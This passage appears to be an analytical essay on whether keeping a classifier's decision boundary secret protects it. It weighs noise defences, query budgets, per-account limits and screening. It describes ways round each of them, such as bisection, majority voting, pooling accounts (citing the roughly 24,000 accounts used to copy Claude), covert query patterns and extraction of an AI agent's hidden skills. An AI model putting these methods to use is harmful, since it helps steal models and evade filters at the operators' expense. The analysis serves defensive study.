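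They then tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which answers each query with a linear classifier newly drawn from a collection of accurate ones. Far from the boundary the classifiers nearly all agree, so most users lose little. The classifiers disagree close to the boundary, where the active methods' queries cluster. About half the answers to those queries were wrong, so majority voting fails there.

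A cruder method succeeded. The observer submits random inputs spread evenly over a sphere, multiplies each by +1 if it is accepted or −1 if it is rejected, and adds up the results. Accepted inputs tend to point in the same direction as the weights and rejected ones in the opposite direction, so the sum lines up with the weights of the average classifier, even though the defence has made the sharp boundary gradual. Reaching an error of 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, which would cost about $1, and reaching 0.001 took about 10 million, which would cost about $1,000.

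### Noise that is fixed for each input

The operator can stop simple repetition by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same input comes back. The observer can then submit nearby scores instead. If scores have six decimals, about 977 of them lie between two neighbouring thresholds of the gate. These scores all have the same correct answer but separate noise, so the observer can take a majority vote over the answers they receive.

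Stored noise protects more when inputs are coarse. If there were only one score between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, the two would differ in a single stored answer. At p = 0.4, nobody could tell them apart from a trace of any length with less than a 40% chance of error. Thresholds 40 positions apart would differ in 40 answers, and a majority vote over 40 answers is wrong only about one time in ten, so the rough position would still leak. Stored noise also treats some honest users worse, because an applicant whom the gate rejected due to a flip would be rejected every time they reapplied with the same score.

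*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) describes a defence for services that predict costs and return the cheapest option, such as a delivery route. When the predicted costs are close to a point where another option would become the cheapest, the service picks at random among the close options. It stores the choice for that set of options rather than for the individual input, so a neighbouring input with the same set gets the stored choice instead of a new random one.

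Applied to the gate, this would mean giving the same answer for every score within a distance Δ of the threshold. The visible boundary would move to one edge of that zone, and bisection would find the edge in about ten answers. An observer who knew Δ could then narrow the original threshold to two possible positions. Finding the edge would also be enough to learn exactly which scores the gate accepts, because the gate would apply the shifted boundary to its users.

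### Noise only near the boundary

Most users' inputs lie far from the boundary, while attackers search close to it, so an operator might add noise only there. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) does this with an extra layer on top of a yes-or-no classifier. For each new input, the layer moves each feature up and down by Δ, one at a time, and checks whether the label changes. With 113 features, that takes up to 226 extra evaluations of the model per query. If any label changes, the input is in the sensitive zone, and the layer may flip the answer before storing and returning it. Answers outside the zone stay truthful. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that a later attack succeeds against the layer if answers are not stored.

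Their guarantee, boundary differential privacy, concerns pairs of answers from the zone. After an observer sees two of them, the odds that the two correct labels are the same must stay between e^-ε and e^ε. At ε = 0.01, the setting in their main experiments, the layer flips 46.5% of the answers in the zone. By the ordinary definition, a single answer with this much noise has a privacy parameter of 0.142, fourteen times the stated figure. The two figures differ because comparing two noisy labels squares the small bias in each.

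Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two datasets, one of edible and poisonous mushrooms and one of census incomes, using a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. The attacker searched along lines for boundary points and trained a copy, using up to 20,000 queries. The layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original on sensitive inputs by up to 12%. More than 80% of all replies were still correct, except for the logistic regression on incomes. Compared with flips spread evenly over all inputs and tuned to give the same overall agreement, the layer lowered agreement on sensitive inputs by a further 5% to 7%.

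In their tests, agreement usually stopped rising before 5,000 queries. They conclude that the layer limits how much an attacker can extract, however many queries the attacker makes. But a plateau under one attack doesn't limit what other attacks can extract, and their guarantee covers only two answers rather than thousands. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) also notes that agreement in these experiments came close to 90% with many queries.

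In the gate example, the layer stores noise separately for each input, so one way for an observer to get around it is to take a majority vote of the answers for neighbouring scores. With 46.5% of answers flipped, a vote over about 330 of them gives the correct label nine times out of ten.

The second way is faster and uses the truthful answers. Outside the zone, ten neighbouring scores always get the same answer. Inside it, where some answers are flipped, ten neighbouring answers all agree only about 0.24% of the time. An observer can test whether a position is inside the zone by querying ten neighbouring scores, and can find both edges of the zone by bisection. As with abstentions near the boundary, the threshold is at the midpoint between the edges. If both edges lie between 0 and 1, this takes about 220 queries and fails at most about 5% of the time. Flipping 40% of all answers would have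 required at least 276 queries.

An operator can hide the threshold's position within the zone by placing the zone at a random position that contains the threshold and answering queries inside it with a fair coin. For a zone 0.1 wide, about 102 thresholds remain possible and equally likely, and an observer cannot narrow them down further from any trace. This perfect secrecy applies only within the zone, because the observer can still rule out thresholds outside it. If scores are evenly spread, honest users get 5% wrong answers. The observer can still estimate the threshold to within 0.05 by guessing the middle of the zone. Doubling the zone's width doubles both the users' error rate and the observer's margin of error.

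### Budgets for information

An operator can set a budget for mutual information and count each answer's leakage against it, instead of choosing the noise in advance. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) does this to protect a model's training data. The operator draws the training set at random from a larger pool. For each query, the operator calculates how much the answer would vary between the possible training sets, then adds just enough noise to keep the leakage within that answer's share of the budget. If all the possible models give nearly the same answer, very little noise is needed.

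As in the keyword example, a leakage figure calculated from the observer's initial uncertainty can be too low when users choose queries based on earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues' service therefore tracks what an ideal observer would believe about the training set given all the answers so far, and calibrates the noise in the next answer to those beliefs. They prove that the total leakage is then at most the sum of the shares. Earlier results for a fixed secret and adaptive queries either gave leakage bounds that grew with the square of the number of answers or required noise that was not adjusted to how stable the answers were.

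If each answer leaks at most 2^(−32) nats, a million answers leak at most 0.00023 nats in total. An attacker trying to tell whether a particular image was in the training set would then be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the service still classified 87.79% of images correctly.

The same budget would make the gate useless. If all thresholds are equally likely, an answer at 0.5 that carries only 2^(−32) nats about the threshold is correct about 50.001% of the time. Training data are easier to hide because a model's predictions barely change when it trains on a different half of the pool. A boundary's position can't be hidden this way because wherever two candidate boundaries disagree, the correct answer gives information about which one is true. A correct answer reveals nothing about the boundary only when the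 observer can already predict it.

To keep serving users after the budget runs out, Zhu and colleagues use 210,000 private answers to label public images and train a second model on them. That model reaches 91.86% accuracy, and the attacker's success stays below 50.49% however often anyone queries it. The operator can publish this model and still protect the private training data, but publishing it reveals its complete decision boundary.

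### Limits per account

Limiting the number of queries does not make each answer less accurate, and the lower bounds apply directly within a single account. If the gate flips 40% of its answers and allows 40 queries per account, someone with one account will name the wrong threshold at least 78% of the time.

An observer can open several accounts, or different users can pool their answers. The calculation depends only on the combined trace. Seven accounts provide 280 answers, so the 276-answer minimum no longer rules out a 10% error. With 23 accounts the observer has 920 answers, enough for the fixed-length noisy search, which needs 910 at this noise level. The observer runs a single search, switching accounts every 40 questions.

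The campaigns to copy Claude used about 24,000 accounts. Limiting each account to 100 exchanges would have inconvenienced many ordinary users and still allowed the copiers about 2.4 million exchanges.

An operator who can't tell which accounts belong together could count everyone's answers against a single limit. The gate would then have to stop answering before it had given 276 answers, even if each question came from a different, unrelated person. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to defences that monitor queries. They argue that an operator who can't rule out collusion has to analyse all queries together, which produces many false alarms and eventually shuts down the service early.

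Requiring users to do some computation for every answer can deter extraction without recognising accounts. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes doing this with a puzzle that the user has to solve. If the puzzles are equally hard for everyone, pooling accounts doesn't reduce the total work. But when a few hundred answers are enough to locate the boundary, each puzzle has to be hard to deter anybody, and honest users have to solve them too. Making the puzzles harder as an account's past use grows is easier on occasional users, but an attacker can again spread the queries over several accounts.

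### Screening queries

The remaining option is to screen for queries that resemble an attack, such as a series that closes in on one point, as bisection does. Bisection is easy to recognise. At best, screening forces the attacker to send only queries that look like ordinary traffic, which removes most of the advantage of choosing them. On the noiseless gate, if ordinary scores are evenly spread, the attacker then needs about 2,360 answers instead of 10.

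Detecting attacks also means flagging some honest users. At a service with a million users, a rule that wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would block about 1,000 honest accounts, perhaps to catch the 23 in the example above. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues derive upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of defences that remember past queries, and study the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Detection also requires an accurate model of honest traffic. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* criticises one warning system for assuming that honest inputs follow the same distribution as the training data.

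*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023; preprint 2022) presents a cryptographic result that limits what any practical defence can achieve by analysing the distribution of a client's queries to detect extraction. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model.

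Karchmer first shows that a defence can be both. Suppose the screener accepts only clients whose queries look like random draws from ordinary traffic. If the model is too hard for any efficient method to learn from random examples, an attacker who passes the screener can't copy it. This security depends on the model's complexity, so it doesn't extend to a simple boundary such as the gate's threshold or a weighted sum.

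The main theorem shows that if learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient defence for models computable by moderate-size decision trees can be sound while also meeting a basic form of completeness. Learning parity with noise means recovering a secret string of bits from reports of whether the number of ones in various random sets of positions is odd or even, when some of the reports are false. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for long strings, even with far more than polynomial time.

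The proof uses an attack that Karchmer developed from earlier work with Canetti on "covert learning". The attacker prepares queries that no efficient screener can distinguish from honest traffic, but a hidden pattern in them lets the attacker reconstruct the model from the answers. The attacker writes all the queries in advance, so the screener can't detect the attack by looking for a sequence of narrowing questions. A screener with unlimited computing power might still detect the pattern. The theorem doesn't cover a hard limit on the number of answers, because such a limit also stops honest clients and so isn't complete.

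## Whether a boundary that is hard to locate keeps a system safe

An operator could argue from the lower bounds to the safety of a system in six steps:

1. The observer gets at most n answers.
2. Each answer leaks at most C bits about the boundary.
3. The candidate set is large, with M equally likely boundaries.
4. So the observer can't name the boundary reliably, because the error probability is at least 1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ M.
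5. So the boundary is secret.
6. So nobody can exploit it.

The operator has to show that the first three statements hold for the system. If they do, the fourth follows from Fano's inequality. But an observer who can't identify the exact boundary may still know most of what matters about it, and an attacker may not need to know it at all.

### Whether the premises hold

The limit on answers has to cover everything the observer can collect, including answers from pooled accounts and from other people. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with a secret scoring algorithm. A data-donation platform gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the algorithm. Each donor knew only their own case, so a per-person limit would not have capped the total number of answers, n.

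The leakage per answer is hard to cap when a system replies with more than a label. *Daydreaming* proves a Fano bound for an attacker who tries to identify an AI agent's hidden skill, meaning the instructions and files that its owner keeps secret while selling finished tasks. The bound uses a cap C on the leakage per answer, which must hold for every state of knowledge the attacker might reach. *Daydreaming* does not claim that the bound is informative at its budgets of 43 and 96 calls, because no certified upper limit on C was available.

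By a rough calculation, if there were 2^1,000 possible skills, the bound would guarantee a 10% error at 43 calls only if the limit on what each call could leak, C, were at most 20.9 bits. At 96 calls, C could be at most 9.4 bits. With the vocabulary of 100,000 assumed earlier, a 1,000-token reply could carry about 16,600 bits. Most of that capacity surely has nothing to do with the skill, but the bound needs a certified limit. C also depends on what customers see. Some services show which tools the agent called so that customers can check the work, and an operator who starts doing this has to recalculate C.

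The size of the candidate set, M, depends on what the observer already knows, which the operator can only guess. Even if M is right, the bound is an average over all the candidates and doesn't guarantee that each one is hard to locate, as *Daydreaming* points out for its own bound. If the operator picked a threshold of 0.5 because it is a round number, the average over 1,024 thresholds greatly overstates how hard it is to locate.

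### Five answers from the gate

Suppose all the premises hold for the noiseless gate, and the operator allows only five answers. Bisection then leaves 32 of the 1,024 thresholds, so an observer who has to name the exact one is wrong 31 times in 32. This error rate is better for the operator than the 40% minimum given by the short form of Fano's inequality.

The five bits that remain secret provide very little protection, however, because the 32 remaining thresholds are adjacent. The observer knows the position to within 1/32 of the scale, and the middle of that range is never off by more than 1/64. If the scale represents payments of up to $1,000, a thief who always sends the highest amount known to pass gets at most $31.25 less per payment than the largest amount that would go through.

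For other systems, an opponent who is missing even a few bits has nothing useful. A six-digit keypad lock won't open if one digit is wrong, so the right measure of its safety is the probability of naming the exact code. For a threshold, the operator should calculate the bound for the precision an opponent needs, which may be far coarser than the precision of the setting. An opponent who can't reliably name the exact threshold may also still do so too often. A thief who uses five answers at each of 100 shops with independent thresholds will name about three of the thresholds exactly.

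Hidden skills are a more extreme case, because part of the secret is impossible to recover but also worthless to an attacker. *Daydreaming* proves that no number of calls can reveal a skill's exact files if they contain material that never affects the results, since two versions that differ only in such material are non-identifiable. With about 32 calls per skill, the attack in the paper still reproduced between 36% and 87% of the improvement the skills brought, depending on the model behind the service.

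### Getting past a boundary without finding it

An attacker who needs only one input on the far side of the boundary may still care which one. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) study a spammer who wants to change a blocked message as little as possible so that it passes the filter. The spammer already knows a harmless message that passes, so finding an arbitrary input on the far side takes no queries. The paper examines how many queries the spammer needs to find a passing message that is nearly as close to the original as possible.

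Nelson and colleagues assume that either the caught messages or the passing ones form a convex set. Suppose the caught ones do, and define a message's cost as a weighted sum of the changes to its D features. The spammer picks a cost c and tries the 2D messages that reach it by raising or lowering a single feature. If one of them passes, the spammer has a passing message of cost c. If the filter catches all of them, it must also catch every mixture of them, because the caught set is convex. These mixtures include every message with a cost of c or less, so every passing message has a cost above c. Either result narrows the range that contains the lowest cost of a passing message, and the spammer can repeat the test with a new c without learning what the filter does elsewhere.

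A refined version of this search takes at most L + 2D(2⌈√L⌉ + 1) queries, where D is the number of features and L is the number of times the range has to be halved on a logarithmic scale. With 100 features, and upper and lower limits on the minimum cost that start a factor of 1,000 apart, getting within 1% of the minimum takes ten halvings and at most 1,810 queries. Nelson and colleagues cite a result showing that the number of queries needed to locate the whole boundary of a general convex set grows exponentially with the number of features. So a boundary can be practically impossible to map even when getting past it takes relatively few queries.

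This isn't true of every filter and every kind of cost. If the passing messages form the convex set, their method takes on the order of D⁵ queries, or ten billion for 100 features. If the caught messages form the convex set but the cost is the straight-line distance, they prove that no efficient method exists. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum cost then takes at least 2 × 10³⁷ queries in the worst case, and getting within a factor of two takes at least 1.3 million. But a spammer who can accept a little more than ten times the minimum cost can go back to changing one feature at a time. The filter's safety therefore depends on the attacker's costs as well as the boundary.

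Nelson and colleagues also warn that real attackers face obstacles their model leaves out. A spammer may not know which features the filter uses. Spammers can submit only real emails, so one who finds a favourable combination of feature values must still write a message that has them. The filter's replies may also be noisy or partly hidden.

### Attackers who need many errors

Secrecy protects better against an attacker who wants a system to fail on many inputs. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries this attacker needs. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning method, but not the training data. After q yes-or-no answers, the attacker must commit to a rule that moves each input by at most a set distance. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as someone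 who knew the classifier completely could cause.

The proof works by counting traces, as in the argument that the noiseless gate takes ten answers. Suppose any single rule succeeds against at most a fraction s of the classifiers that training could have produced. Since q answers can form at most 2^q traces, the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q rules and succeeds with probability at most 2^q × s. Succeeding 99% of the time therefore takes at least log₂(0.99/s) queries, which is 20 queries if s is one in a million.

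This bound limits the attack directly, so it doesn't depend on the weak inference from secrecy to safety. Głuch and Urbanke summarise their result as a rule of thumb that boundaries with higher entropy are safer, but this holds only if the boundaries differ in ways that call for different attacks. If one attack rule works against most of the candidates, s is large and the bound is close to zero, however many candidates there are.

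The learning method can greatly affect how many queries an attacker needs. Głuch and Urbanke analyse an artificial task in which the two classes lie on parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so an attacker who finds its boundary in one place learns almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed against this classifier grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is instead a straight line, an attacker can locate it by finding two points on it with two bisections, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

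They also prove that accuracy helps if the attacker can't predict where the mistakes will fall. Suppose a classifier errs on one input in 10²⁰, no input is more likely than that to be misclassified, and an attacker with full knowledge could fool it on half of all inputs. Their formula then guarantees that an attack takes at least 64 queries, which is fewer than an ordinary customer might make in an afternoon. The guarantee is this small because it grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the error rate.

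An operator can deliberately add uncertainty. Głuch and Urbanke describe a method that randomises an existing classifier while at most doubling its error rate. Ignoring constants, an attack then needs at least r/√d queries, where d is the number of features and r is the distance between the classes divided by the size of the permitted change. With 100 features and classes a distance of 1 apart, the minimum is 100 queries for changes of 0.001 but only ten for changes of 0.01.

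None of these guarantees covers an attacker who needs only a single error. In the nearest-neighbour example, the density of training examples doesn't depend on how many there are, so weak spots occur at the same rate everywhere. The attacker can search any stretch of the line segments until they find one, and the expected number of queries doesn't grow with the training set.

### Two views of secrecy

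In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the equipment fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, his principle is that a system should be secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, an operator should design a system as if its boundary were public.

A decision threshold makes a poor secret key. A wrong guess at a lock with a million possible codes rules out only one of them, while a well-chosen query to the system rules out half of the possible thresholds. An operator can also replace a leaked code without changing who may enter, but moving a leaked threshold changes which customers the system accepts and may make it perform worse. In a 2016 paper that introduced the study of applicants who game a known classifier, Hardt and colleagues rejected secrecy for similar reasons. As quoted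 by Ghalme and colleagues, they argued that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions.

A payment service that follows the principle might require a code from the cardholder's phone for every payment above $400, and publish that limit. A thief who knows the limit still can't produce the code, but can make payments of $399, so the operator has to choose a limit at which those losses are tolerable. The operator would have to do that even with a secret limit if a few declined payments are enough to find it.

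The opposing view is that a determined observer will find the boundary, but secrecy still helps because the search costs money. Finding the gate's threshold by bisection takes ten payments, of which about five fail. If each failure costs a thief a stolen card worth $20, the search costs about $100. Spread over 1,000 later payments, that is ten cents each, too little to deter anyone. But if the operator moves the threshold often enough that each search is useful for only 20 payments, the cost rises to $5 per payment, which may be more than the thief gains by knowing the limit. The search also gives the operator a chance to notice the thief. Publishing the threshold would give up both advantages.

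This view is most persuasive where nobody knows how to build a system that would stay safe if attackers knew its boundary. Głuch and Urbanke point to learning tasks where accurate classifiers are easy to find but robust ones are infeasible to compute or may not exist. In such cases, it doesn't help to tell the operator to fix the classifier instead of hiding it. Limiting queries might still prevent most of the damage that attackers could do with full knowledge of the boundary.

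Secrecy does little harm to honest users if they can get the right result without knowing the rule. People who write ordinary emails, for example, don't adjust them to the spam filter. Loan applicants do adjust their applications, and hiding the rule from them can harm both them and the lender.

### People judged by a rule they can't see

Suppose a lender considers applicants qualified if their true score is at least 0.6, and any applicant can raise their score by up to 0.1 through cosmetic changes, such as opening more credit cards. The lender allows for this by setting the cut-off at 0.7 and publishing it. Applicants with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 raise them to 0.7, and nobody below 0.6 can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes.

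Now suppose the lender hides the cut-off and applicants believe it is 0.68. Those with true scores between 0.58 and 0.68 raise them to 0.68, and those between 0.68 and 0.70 change nothing because they expect approval. The lender rejects both groups, including every qualified applicant with a true score below 0.70. If scores are evenly spread, this error of 0.02 in the applicants' estimate causes the lender to misjudge about 10% of all applicants. An error of the same size in the other direction does less harm. If applicants believe the cut-off is 0.72, those with true scores below 0.62 don't try to reach it, so the lender loses only the qualified applicants between 0.60 and 0.62. Those between 0.70 and 0.72 raise their scores unnecessarily.

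Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the lender's error rate the price of opacity. It is 10 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second. They prove that, for a given rule, everyone whose result changes because of secrecy goes from approval to rejection. They also show that secrecy must increase the lender's error rate if the proportion of such people is more than twice the error rate under the published rule.

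Secrecy can also reduce the lender's errors, when most of the people it turns away are unqualified. Suppose the lender makes no allowance for gaming and sets the cut-off at 0.6. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone from 0.5 upwards is approved, and the lender is wrong about 10% of applicants. If it hides the cut-off and applicants believe it is 0.58, those who try to game it fall short and the lender makes no mistakes. This advantage depends on applicants guessing too low. If they believe the cut-off is 0.62, everyone from 0.52 upwards is still approved.

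Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of hiding a classifier's rule using data on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. They trained a classifier that accounts for gaming and simulated applicants who learn about it from a limited number of earlier decisions. When applicants had few examples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the increase was still about 4 points. The applicants' behaviour was simulated, and the classifier predicted the platform's own credit grade rather than whether borrowers repaid, so these figures don't measure an actual lender's losses.

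The harm fell mostly on people with little information. When applicants saw very few examples, roughly half of the qualified ones lost an approval that the published rule would have given them. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to simulate applicants who learn only from their connections' results. One applicant would have got a loan on her true data, but the lender had refused all but one of the people she could learn from, so she changed her application and the lender turned her down.

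Laws that give people a right to an explanation limit how secret an operator can keep a decision rule. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, read Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as entitling someone denied a loan by a machine-learning system to an explanation. If the lender's classifier is linear and the explanation is a counterfactual, that one explanation can reveal the entire boundary.

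### The same bounds limit auditors

An auditor who has only the system's answers faces the same lower bounds as an attacker. An attacker can get around a per-account query limit by opening more accounts, but an auditor who works openly under one name can't, so the limit may stop only the auditor.

Many audits don't need to locate the boundary, though. To find out whether a lender treats two groups differently, an auditor may only have to estimate the difference between their approval rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, decisions on about 1,480 randomly chosen applicants from each group are enough to estimate this difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number is the same whether the lender uses a weighted sum or a network with billions of parameters, whereas copying the boundary of even a small neural network has taken billions of queries.

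Ajarra and Basu object that such an estimate doesn't show where the unequal treatment occurs. They also say it takes as much work as learning the model, which can be true of simple rules but not of complicated ones. Rebuilding the model would show where the groups' treatment differs, but would also give the auditor a copy of something the operator wants to protect. They propose that the auditor instead learn "bias probes", functions that compare how the system treats members of different groups. If a reply gives only the difference between two decisions, for example, a difference of zero doesn't show whether the system accepted both people or rejected both.

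The number of comparisons needed depends partly on what Ajarra and Basu call the inter-group star number. It counts the comparisons that candidates can change one at a time while leaving the others as they were. A large value creates the same difficulty as the hidden interval, since each possible difference needs its own query. If the star number is at least 50, their lower bound for a precision of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure is about 47 comparisons, ignoring constants. A second term in the bound grows with the complexity of the candidate set, so a complicated system can still take many comparisons to audit even if the auditor doesn't reconstruct it.

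They report that an auditor can estimate unfairness accurately while several different models still fit all the replies. This gives the operator some protection, but the remaining models may differ very little, like the 32 candidates left for the gate after five answers. The same researchers also prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons sufficient to identify every candidate model is NP-complete. This protects the operator less than it may seem, because the corresponding problem is NP-complete for ordinary yes-or-no tests too, and a simple greedy method finds a list at most a logarithmic factor longer than the shortest. An attacker can use the longer list or settle for an approximate copy.

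Ajarra and Basu describe a fundamental trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing, which is more severe if the operator is dishonest. They consider an operator who starts to falsify replies when the auditor's estimate of unfairness gets too high. If each part of a reply is false with a probability below one half, regardless of what came before, a modified version of their method still works but needs some extra queries. But an operator who recognises the auditor can answer all its queries from a fair model and use an unfair one for everybody else, and the auditor cannot detect this however many queries it makes.

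An auditor who can read the rule directly, under a duty of confidentiality, is not limited by the query bounds but still has to check that the operator actually uses that rule. One way is to send queries through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. Attackers disguise their queries in the same way, so an operator that gets better at detecting them also makes this check harder.
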